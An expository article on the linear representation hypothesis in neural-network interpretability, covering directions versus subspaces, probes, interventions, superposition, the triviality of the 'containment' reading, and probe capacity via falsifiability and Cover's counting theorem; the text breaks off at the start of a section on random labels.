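# Subspaces of unlimited dimension and the content of the linear representation hypothesis

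## Directions, subspaces and what the hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how artificial neural networks store information. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers that encodes facts about the input, such as whether a sentence is in French or which day of the week it mentions. According to the hypothesis, each such fact corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. Much of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies on this idea. If it holds, researchers can read and alter a network's internal state with elementary linear algebra.

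The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common only recently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found five papers on Google Scholar that used it up to the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025. Its meaning broadened over the same years. Early statements of the hypothesis tied each fact to a single direction, while later ones also allow a plane or a larger flat region, called a subspace.

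### Vectors, lines and planes

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces at one position in a text. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. It is also a vector, an arrow from the origin (all zeros) to that point. In GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768. For a three-dimensional example, suppose a tiny network has produced the activation (2, 1, 5).

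A direction is a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product measures how far the activation extends along it, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2.

A linear subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. For example, the points (a, b, 0) form a plane, and adding two of them or multiplying one by any number gives another point in that plane. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted away from the origin. The points (a, b, 5) form one, but adding two of them gives a point outside the set, because its last coordinate is 10.

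Projecting an activation onto a subspace means replacing it with the nearest point in that subspace. Projecting (2, 1, 5) onto the plane of points (a, b, 0) gives (2, 1, 0), so the third number is lost. The rank of a linear map, such as a projection, is the number of dimensions its outputs span, so this projection has rank 2. Projecting the same activation onto the line along (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (1.2, 1.6, 0), and that projection has rank 1.

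A concept is a property of the input with two or more possible values. To test whether the activations encode a concept, researchers usually use a linear probe, which consists of d weights and a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, sums the products and adds the constant. Researchers adjust the weights on inputs whose concept value they know until the sum predicts that value. For example, a probe for French with weights (1, −1, 0) and constant 0 returns 1 for the activation (2, 1, 5). If positive sums stand for French, the probe classifies the input as French. For a concept with seven values, such as the day of the week, the probe computes seven sums and picks the largest.

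A good probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, in which they replace part of the activation from one input with the same part from another, run the rest of the network on the altered activation and observe the output. For example, if the two activations are (2, 1, 5) and (7, 3, 9), swapping the part in the plane of points (a, b, 0) turns the first into (7, 3, 5). If that plane holds only the weekday, the answer should change as though only the weekday had changed. Interesting planes rarely line up with the coordinates, so in practice researchers rotate the activations, swap some of the rotated coordinates and rotate back.

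### From word vectors to the 2022 statement

Researchers first noticed meaningful directions in word embeddings, tables that give each word a fixed vector. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", lands close to "queen". Talk of subspaces goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which sought to remove gender stereotypes from an embedding with 300 dimensions. The differences "she" minus "he", "woman" minus "man" and "daughter" minus "son" are not parallel, as they would be if gender were exactly one direction. This is partly because words have several senses ("man" can also be a verb, as in "man a station"). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences for ten such pairs and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which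 they vary most. One direction explained most of the variance, and they used it as the gender direction.

They still wrote their algorithm for the general case. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding k perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₖ, and the projection of a word vector v onto it is (v·b₁)b₁ + … + (v·bₖ)bₖ. When k = 1, the subspace "is simply a direction". The user chooses k, and the only condition is that it be at least 1.

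*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks, gave the hypothesis its present form. It called a representation linear "if features correspond to directions in activation space". A feature here is a function of the input that the activations encode, such as how strongly a text expresses anger. Each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ. When several features are present with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. This is the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis. It does not require a feature to be a simple function of the text. Detecting anger may take many nonlinear steps, and only the last one, from the feature values to the activation, has to be linear.

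Elhage and colleagues had two main reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with a single dot product. They acknowledged that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They had no definition of "feature" that satisfied them, so they used one they called slightly circular: a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

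At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be perpendicular to one another. A network can store more than d features by using nearly perpendicular directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This helps when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. They trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five as a regular pentagon, with neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart. A feature with the value 1 then also registers as 0.31 along each neighbour's direction and as −0.81 along the remaining two. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once and a nonlinear step filters out the residue. The number of nearly perpendicular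 directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so spaces with hundreds of dimensions have far more room.

Superposition makes features hard to find because no coordinate corresponds to a single feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network used to recover the features. It learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of directions used. Reconstructing the activation (3, 3) takes two entries if the dictionary contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only one, with a coefficient of about 4.2, if it also contains (0.71, 0.71). The method is based on the claim that activations are sums of many sparse features, each in its own nearly orthogonal direction or subspace. This claim can be called the decomposition reading of the hypothesis.

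### Three notions of a linear representation

Other researchers have used the same term differently. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) distinguishes three notions. In the subspace notion, the differences between words that contrast in one concept, such as "woman" and "man" or "queen" and "king", all belong to a common subspace, which Park and colleagues specify is one-dimensional. In the measurement notion, a linear probe on the activations gives the probability of a concept's value. In the intervention notion, a concept can be steered by adding a suitable vector to the activation, which changes that concept, say from English to French, without changing others.

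The readout and intervention readings of the hypothesis both generalise beyond single directions. On the readout reading, a linear function of the activations recovers a concept's value. On the intervention reading, changing the activation inside a subspace changes the concept, and only that concept, in the model's behaviour.

Park and colleagues proved that their three notions are connected for concepts with two values. At its last layer, a language model has an activation λ for the text so far and a vector γ for every word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of the dot product λ·γ. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the differences for all female–male pairs are positive multiples of one vector, then the log-odds for each pair equal a positive constant times the dot product of λ with that vector.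 This connects the subspace notion to measurement, because a linear probe computes a dot product with a fixed vector. Another of their theorems gives conditions under which steering, by adding a vector to λ, raises the odds of the female word without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender.

These proofs apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas most probing and steering experiments give their clearest results in the middle layers. In those layers, evidence for one notion is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation forms, which a probe can establish, from whether later computation uses it, which requires an intervention to establish.

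Reading features out of an activation can also differ from decomposing the activation into features, even when every feature has just one dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines linear representation as the activation being a weighted sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility as a linear probe being able to recover each weight to within a small error. Its example has a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Suppose the cat vector is (1, 0) and the happy vector is (1, 1), which are not perpendicular. A text with cat value 2 and happy value 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) returns the cat value, 2, and the probe (0, 1) returns the happy value, 3. Both readings are exact because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. The vector that reads a feature is therefore generally different from the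 vector the network uses to write it.

When a network represents many features as a linear sum, requiring that they also be linearly readable increases the number of dimensions it needs. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoder is allowed, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover them all, up to a constant factor. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with an unrestricted decoder, but nearly quadruples the dimensions needed with linear probes.

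### From directions to subspaces

A concept with two values has only one contrast, which a single direction can encode. The seven days of the week are seven points, which can span up to six dimensions. In May 2024, Engels, Liao and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. The months also form a circle, as do the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. To find these shapes, they grouped directions from sparse autoencoder dictionaries that were similar or tended to be active together, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the result.

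A single line cannot represent the weekly cycle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly in order around a circle of radius 1, Tuesday falls at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the two coincide on the horizontal axis. Some tilted line would keep all seven days apart, but no line can place every day next to both the day before it and the day after it, because the days at either end would have only one neighbour. Mendel (2024) argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the days' order around the circle is a much more interesting finding than their sharing a subspace.

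Engels and colleagues took the existing hypothesis to be that all representations are one-dimensional lines, and offered the circles as counterexamples. They proposed instead that an activation is a sum V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix with one column per number. For the weekdays in GPT-2, f is the pair of coordinates on the circle, and V has two columns of 768 entries that span the circle's plane. The lines and planes of different features are nearly orthogonal, as the directions were before. A further condition, irreducibility, excludes features that are just two unrelated features put together.

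Anthropic, the AI company where much of the 2022 work took place, replied in its *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). Chris Olah acknowledged there that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* "conflates two importantly different claims", that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he takes to concern how they add and scale. He recalled that the 2022 paper had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, which never appeared. He thought linearity was much the deeper claim, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, while a failure of linearity would force the field to start over. Multidimensional features are also compatible with the evidence from probes. Each point on the weekday circle defines a ray from the origin, so someone who looks only for Tuesday will still find a direction.

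One could object that a plane is then just a collection of directions. *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with colour. A network might store amounts of red, green and blue along three fixed directions, or it might store a colour as a point on a disc of hues, with similar colours close together. Olah thought that any multidimensional feature could probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He saw continuity, such as a place for midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description.

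Engels and colleagues later changed their title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which contradicts less of the old hypothesis. But usage has not settled. Lee and colleagues still list the weekday circles among non-linear representations, as evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that all the features a network uses are directions. Yet their own definition allows vector-valued features and requires only that a linear map plus a constant recover them. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to the two coordinates of the circle, so the circle seems to qualify as linear by that definition. Lee and colleagues criticize the weak form, which says that some features are directions, more strongly because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some".

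Extending the hypothesis from directions to subspaces raises a similar worry that it could avoid refutation. Engels and colleagues limited this by proposing that activations are sums of "sparse low-dimensional irreducible features", so each feature's subspace must have few dimensions. The hypothesis does not specify how few. Without that limit, and without requiring linear readout, a sparse sum or a successful intervention, only the containment reading remains, which claims that the information about a concept is present in some subspace, whatever decoder it takes to extract it.

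The whole activation space is itself a linear subspace, so some subspace always contains whatever the activations encode about a concept. The claim that networks store concepts in subspaces therefore rules nothing out unless there is a limit on the subspace or on how the concept may be extracted from it.

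## Why some subspace always contains the information

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give the subspace version of the hypothesis in its plainest wording. They study how language models encode grammatical properties, such as whether a verb is singular or plural. Their "linear subspace hypothesis" postulates that for each such concept there is a linear subspace that "contains all of the information about a concept". Taken alone, this sentence is true of every concept in every network:

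1. A subspace contains the information about a concept if the activation's projection onto it reveals as much about the concept as the whole activation does. Any method of working out the concept from the projection is allowed.
2. If a subspace contains the information, so does every larger subspace that includes it. Anyone who has the projection onto the larger one can project again and obtain the projection onto the smaller one.
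3. The whole activation space is a linear subspace, and projecting onto it changes nothing. It therefore contains whatever the layer carries about any concept.
4. So for every concept there is a linear subspace that contains the information about it.

To reach the conclusion, we only need to apply the definition to the whole space. The premise about larger subspaces matters because it means no subspace can fail to contain the information by being too large. This premise is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory, according to which processing a signal, here by projecting it, never adds information about its source.

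Guerner and colleagues add two conditions to that sentence. The subspace must have dimension one less than the number of values the concept can take, and it must represent nothing but the concept.

The conclusion requires the layer to carry information about the concept. This is nearly guaranteed for transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible, because there are always weights that give the two prompts different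 activations. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent, the usual training method, does not move them into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same activation. The smallest distance between two prompts' activations in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each without error from GPT-2 Small's activations at every position in a layer.

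If the activation determines the prompt, it also determines everything that follows from the prompt. For example, if the prompt contains a 200-digit number, the activation contains the information about whether that number is prime, even if no part of the network can compute it. On the containment reading, the network therefore encodes primality in a linear subspace.

Defining the subspace by intervention leaves the same problem. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues define a "representation space" for a set of prompts, such as 49 problems in weekday arithmetic. An interchange intervention with a projection matrix P replaces the activation x of one prompt with (I − P)x + Px′, where x′ is the activation of another prompt and I is the identity matrix. P defines a representation space if, for every pair of prompts, the model then gives the answer that belongs to x′. When P is the identity, the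 intervention replaces x entirely with x′, so the model must give that answer. Engels and colleagues note that the identity matrix "trivially" qualifies for every set of prompts, and they then define a minimal representation space as one of the lowest possible rank.

Enlarging a subspace never loses information, but it can make a swap fail, because the swapped-in parts and the remaining old ones may form a combination that no real input produces. Swapping the whole space avoids this risk, since none of the old activation remains.

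### What the argument leaves standing

The argument shows that the containment reading is trivially true. The reading does not depend on linear structure, because the whole space would still contain all the information if every number in the activation were cubed, or if any other reversible function were applied to the activation. Each of the other three readings adds a condition that the whole space may not meet.

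Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different kinds of mathematical object. A steering vector and the weights of a probe are both lists of d numbers, but they behave differently when the units change. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the steering vector (1, 0) must become (2, 0) to have the same effect, while the probe (1, 0) must become (0.5, 0) to give the same reading. A feature with k dimensions is a third kind of object, a k-dimensional subspace. When k = d, the only such subspace is the whole space, so naming it conveys nothing about the feature.

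The readout reading has content because a linear function can fail to recover a concept even when it takes the whole space as input. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"). Suppose the four activations are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept is the product of the two coordinates. Its value is +1 for the first two activations and −1 for the other two. The plane contains all the information about the concept, since the two coordinates determine their product.

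Suppose that a linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b is positive exactly when the product is +1. Its outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to (w₁ + w₂ + b) + (−w₁ − w₂ + b) = 2b, so b must be positive. Its outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) also add up to 2b, so b cannot be positive. No such probe can therefore exist, and a linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

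If the network also stores the product as a third coordinate, the activations become (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). The probe (0, 0, 1) with constant 0 now returns the concept exactly, so one direction is enough. The third coordinate adds no information, because the first two determine it, but it makes the information available to a linear function, which is what the readout reading is about.

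*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, concludes that the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis, with linear readout, is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. This conclusion assumes that exceptions are possible, which they are not under the containment reading.

Lee and colleagues propose making the hypothesis falsifiable by requiring each claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution of inputs, so that nobody can dismiss a counterexample as the wrong feature. Naming all four would not make the containment reading falsifiable, because the whole space would still contain the information. Their definition rules something out because it also limits the decoder to a linear map plus a constant, with a stated margin of error.

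On the readout reading, however, the word "subspace" adds little. A linear probe that computes m weighted sums has m lists of weights, which span at most m dimensions, and anything perpendicular to all of them has no effect on its output. So whenever a linear probe succeeds on the whole space, a small subspace is sufficient. For a concept with two values, that subspace is a line. The remaining worry is that a probe with many weights may succeed too easily.

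In the intervention reading, the word "only" is essential because it requires other concepts to stay as they were. If one text is in French and mentions Monday, and another is in English and mentions Friday, swapping the whole activation changes the weekday as intended, but it also changes the language and everything else. The whole space therefore fails this requirement. The definition of a representation space omits it and requires just that the concept change, which is why the identity matrix qualifies.

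The formula in the decomposition reading, V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, also has a trivial solution, in which a single feature has the activation itself as its value and V₁ is the identity matrix. The reading excludes this solution because it also claims that there are many features, each absent from most inputs, in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Engels and colleagues call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if the dot product of a unit vector from one with a unit vector from the other never exceeds δ in absolute value. If one feature filled the whole space, its subspace would contain every unit vector in any other feature's subspace. The dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1, so the two subspaces could not be nearly orthogonal.

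A more permissive version of the hypothesis also relies on near-orthogonality. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes the set of activations as a Minkowski sum of nearly orthogonal manifolds, which can be curved. Only some of them are rays from the origin. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a line, circle or curved surface, and a Minkowski sum is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each shape. If a single shape were allowed, the set of activations would be a Minkowski sum of itself, so the claim is informative only when there are several shapes and they are nearly orthogonal.

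### One dimension is already enough

If any decoder is allowed, almost every single direction already contains all the information. Limiting the subspace's dimension, for example by claiming that the information about the weekday lies in a plane, therefore does not fix the containment reading.

Take N distinct activations and a direction u. Two activations x and y have the same projection onto u only if u·(x − y) = 0, which means u is perpendicular to their difference. The directions perpendicular to a given difference form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the space and therefore no volume. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of activations, so at most that many hyperplanes are ruled out, and together they still have no volume. A randomly chosen direction therefore gives all N activations different projections with probability one. A decoder that looks up activations by their projections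 can then recover each activation, and with it every concept the activation determines.

The weekday circle from the last section shows this in two dimensions. Tuesday and Sunday coincide on the horizontal axis, but tilting the axis by 10 degrees, to the direction (0.98, 0.17), separates all seven days:

| Day | Projection |
|---|---|
| Monday | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | −0.05 |
| Thursday | −0.81 |
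| Friday | −0.96 |
| Saturday | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 0.48 |

The days are out of order along the line, with Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday, but a table with seven entries is enough to identify the day.

The result extends from finite sets of inputs to all possible texts. Guerner and colleagues point out that the set of activations a language model can produce is countable, because texts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so can the activations they produce. Countably many sets without volume still have no volume when combined. Together with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, this means that one random direction identifies the entire prompt, at least if every number has unlimited precision. The claim that the information lies in a subspace of at most K dimensions is then true for every K ≥ 1.

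An unlimited decoder also makes it impossible to say where a concept is. Removing one random direction leaves d − 1 dimensions, and two activations become equal there only if their difference is parallel to the removed direction. When d is at least 2, the removed direction and the remaining dimensions therefore each almost always contain all the information. In the XOR example, each of the two perpendicular diagonals contains the whole concept. The four points project onto the diagonal through (1, 1) at 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, and the concept is +1 exactly when the projection is not zero. They project onto the other diagonal at 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, and the concept is +1 exactly when the projection is zero.

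The result is consistent with the k·log(m/k) dimensions that Garg and colleagues cite for an unrestricted decoder. In their setting, each active feature can take any value in a continuous range, so the possible activations are uncountable and the argument about excluded hyperplanes fails.

Limited precision also means that a limit on dimension restricts how much information a subspace can hold. A number stored in 32 bits can take about 4.3 billion values. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows about a billion prompts of two tokens and 33 trillion of three. One such number could in principle take a different value for every two-token prompt, but not for every three-token prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the proof of Nikolaou and colleagues from activations to the model's output probabilities, mentions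 the same difference between real numbers and the rounded numbers that computers store.

Noise has a similar effect even when there are enough representable numbers to give each prompt its own. Suppose 100,000 prompts have projections between 0 and 1. The 99,999 gaps between neighbouring projections add up to at most 1, so at least one gap is no larger than about 0.00001, and an error of that size can confuse the two prompts on either side of it. The same prompts can be much further apart in hundreds of dimensions. A claim about the number of dimensions must therefore also assume either a limited decoder or a realistic amount of noise.

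### How the content shrinks as the dimension grows

Suppose we hold such a condition fixed. If the claim "the information lies in at most K dimensions" is true for K = 2, it is also true for K = 3, and so on up to K = d. Raising K never adds results that would refute the claim, and may remove some. Engels and colleagues rely on this when they call the weekday circle linear "in the sense that" it lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Their description has content because it specifies that the subspace is low-dimensional.

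The steps may not be equally informative. For a linear readout with m outputs, limiting the subspace to K dimensions makes no difference once K reaches m, because the readout's weights span at most m dimensions. The claim is then only that a linear readout exists.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must risk refutation. *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2005) describes two methods he gave in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* for comparing how much theories risk. One compares the sets of observations that would refute each theory. Since every circle is an ellipse, any observation that rules out elliptical orbits also rules out circular ones, but not the reverse. The theory that orbits are circles is therefore easier to refute. In the same way, the claim that a subspace of at most one dimension contains the information is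 easier to refute than the claim that a subspace of at most two dimensions does.

Popper's other method says a theory has dimension n, relative to some kind of observation, if no n observations can refute it but some set of n + 1 can. He gave the circle theory dimension three and the ellipse theory dimension five. Corfield and colleagues object that this is wrong by his own definition, because no ellipse passes through three points on a straight line, so three observations could already refute the ellipse theory.

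The definition works without this difficulty for linear subspaces. Consider the claim that the vector differences between contrasting words, such as "she" minus "he", all lie in one subspace of at most K dimensions. Any K differences lie in such a subspace, but if K is less than d, K + 1 linearly independent differences would refute the claim. Its dimension in Popper's sense is therefore K. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten word pairs in a space of 300 dimensions. Ten pairs could refute the claim for K = 9, but not for K = 10. For K = 300, no number of pairs could refute it, so the claim has no dimension in Popper's sense. Real vectors never fit a small subspace exactly, so researchers measure how much of their variance it captures.

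Popper also thought that a theory's testability could be measured by counting its adjustable parameters, with fewer parameters making it more testable. This measure fails for subspaces. Choosing a K-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space requires K(d − K) numbers. When d is 300, that is 299 numbers for a line, 22,500 for a subspace of 150 dimensions and none for the whole space. By this measure, the claim that the whole space contains the information would be the most testable, but no result could refute it.

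Corfield and colleagues reject parameter counting because of a different example. The rule "classify x by the sign of sin(bx)" has one adjustable number, b. Yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points on a line for which every possible labelling can be produced by choosing a suitable value of b. A decoder with one input and one parameter can therefore be almost as flexible as a lookup table, so a limit on decoders has to restrict their flexibility.

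Learning theorists measure this flexibility with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear probes on n numbers, it is n + 1. For two numbers, it is three, and XOR is a labelling of four points that no line in the plane can produce. The Popper dimension of linear probes is always 2, because three points in a row labelled +, −, + cannot be separated linearly in any space. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) attributes the difference to Popper's definition, which requires only one set of observations that can refute the theory. A researcher who can choose inputs freely may therefore refute a linear readout with three activations, while one who cannot choose them may need many more.

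*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) puts finite VC dimension and a form of falsifiability derived from Popper into one framework, and shows that finite VC dimension is the stronger form. The containment reading is not falsifiable in either sense, because with an unlimited decoder it can fit every labelling of every finite set of distinct activations.

### Does the architecture force subspaces?

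The way networks are built could settle in advance even a claim with content. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that transformers have to keep many of their features in linear subspaces. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the activation. Attention heads pass parts of this vector from one position in the text to another through a fixed matrix. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Both matrices are linear maps. According to the paper's "Invariant Subspace Necessity" theorem, any feature decoded through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context.

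The theorem applies to "communicable" features. A feature is communicable if at least two contexts share a value of it and its value can be recovered through the linear map. This requires a list of weights φ such that φ·(Wh) = g(f) in every context, where h is the activation, W the matrix, f the feature's value and g some function. For the value to be recoverable, g must also assign a different number to each value of f. The equation alone does not ensure this, because it holds for any feature when φ and g are zero.

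The proof combines φ and W into a single vector w, so that the feature's readout from an activation h is w·h. If two contexts have the same readout, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues split each activation into a relevant part, whose dot product with w equals the readout, and a remainder perpendicular to w. They define the invariant subspace as the span of the relevant parts.

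This split is not unique, though they call it unique. If w is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 5), the relevant part can be (3, 0) with remainder (0, 5), (3, 2) with remainder (0, 3), or the whole activation with remainder zero. Choosing the whole activation in every context makes the "invariant subspace" the span of all activations, which is the trivial solution again. Requiring the relevant part to lie along w makes the split unique, and the subspace is then the line through w.

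The repaired theorem is correct but establishes little. It assumes that a linear function recovers the feature and concludes that the feature can be recovered from a line. As the discussion of readout showed, every successful linear probe gives such a line, whatever the network's architecture. The conclusion would follow from the architecture only if the architecture guaranteed that such a linear function exists, and in general it does not.

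At the last layer, the log-odds between two possible next tokens are guaranteed to be linear in the activation. In earlier layers, a network can use a concept that no linear probe could read. Suppose an earlier layer produces the four XOR activations, with coordinates x and y. Two neurons in the next layer can compute max(0, x + y) and max(0, −x − y). The sum of their outputs is 2 when the product xy is +1 and 0 when it is −1. Every connection into these neurons is linear, yet the network recovers a concept that was not linearly readable in the previous layer. Saurez and colleagues mention that features used in nonlinear gating, such as the part of attention that decides which positions to read, may not follow the theorem.

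Their experiment with a different output stage is better evidence that architecture matters. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the unembedding with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The information was present but mostly not in linear form, as in the XOR example. The linear probe succeeded in exactly those training runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle, as transformers with a linear output often do on such tasks. Nonlinear output stages evidently allow solutions that a linear one would rule out. But the experiment concerns the stage just before the output, where a linear output forces a model that solves the task to make its answers linearly readable.

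Experiments are still needed to show which concepts satisfy the theorem's assumption, and in which layers. Saurez and colleagues also provide evidence on this. They argue that the vector for a word such as "mammal" gives the direction of the corresponding feature, so it can serve as a probe without training. With the best attention head for each task, this method sorted animals into six classes with 84% accuracy in Llama 3 8B but only 25% in GPT-2 Small. Guessing would give about 17%. GPT-2 Small reached 88% when telling six languages apart. Both models have the linear maps that the theorem requires, so those maps cannot explain why the method works for languages in GPT-2 Small but hardly at all for animals.

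## When many dimensions make linear readout too easy

A linear probe can fail even when it uses the whole activation, as it does on XOR, but XOR has only four points in two dimensions. Activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and each gives the probe another weight to adjust. With enough weights, a probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. If a researcher tests few inputs in many dimensions, the readout reading becomes almost as trivial as the containment reading.

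### Counting the labellings a probe can fit

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out when this happens. N points can be sorted into two classes in 2^N ways. Suppose they lie in d dimensions in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, as randomly scattered points almost surely are. The number of sortings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is then

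C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

In the plane, the boundary is a line through the origin. As the line makes a full turn, it crosses each of the N points twice, and each crossing changes one label, so there are 2N labellings. That is 6 of the 8 possible labellings for three points, but only 20 of 1,024 for ten.

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) proves the formula for any dimension by adding points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows.

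Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have activations with d = 4,096. For 4,096 points, the sum in the formula includes every binomial coefficient of 4,095, so it equals 2^4,095. Doubling it gives 2^4,096, the number of possible labellings, so a probe can fit all of them. For 8,192 points, the sum includes exactly half of the binomial coefficients of 8,191, so a probe can fit half of all labellings. The share falls steeply around 8,192 points, from about 98% at 8,000 to about 1% at 8,400. Adding a constant to the probe effectively adds one dimension, which raises the two thresholds to 4,097 and 8,194.

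In any dimension d, a linear classifier can produce half of the possible labellings when the number of points is 2d. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) proposed 2d as the natural capacity of such a classifier. Unlike the VC dimension, this capacity is the number of points beyond which most labellings of almost every set are not linearly separable.

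Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that for data made up of low-dimensional pieces, the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If all the activations in a dataset lay in a single subspace of 100 dimensions, the capacity would be 200, even if the full space had 4,096 dimensions. Small deviations from the subspace could restore general position, but a probe would need very large weights to exploit them, and the usual penalties discourage large weights.

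### What held-out examples rule out

Fitting 4,096 labelled activations is therefore no evidence that the network represents what the labels describe. Researchers instead test the probe on examples left out of its training. Suppose a coin flip decides each input's label. The probe fits the training examples perfectly, but the remaining flips are independent of the training data, so its expected accuracy on those inputs is 50% in any number of dimensions. On 1,000 held-out examples, its accuracy would rarely exceed 54% by chance.

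Success on held-out examples is surprising because the training data alone rarely settle how a probe will classify a new input, unless the training examples far outnumber the dimensions. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. For random labels in many dimensions, nearly all new points are ambiguous until the training examples outnumber the dimensions by more than two to one. For d = 4,096, the counting formula gives about half still ambiguous after 12,288 training examples and about a ninth after 40,960. If a probe trained on 2,000 examples still classifies new ones correctly, the two classes must be arranged in a way that the training method can pick up, such as two well-separated clusters. Cover did not include such clustering in his analysis.

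Held-out examples do not help if they resemble the training examples too closely. When the word "walk" appears many times in a text, its activations are similar each time. A probe that has learned to label "walk" a verb will usually be right on the next occurrence, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

### Random labels for words

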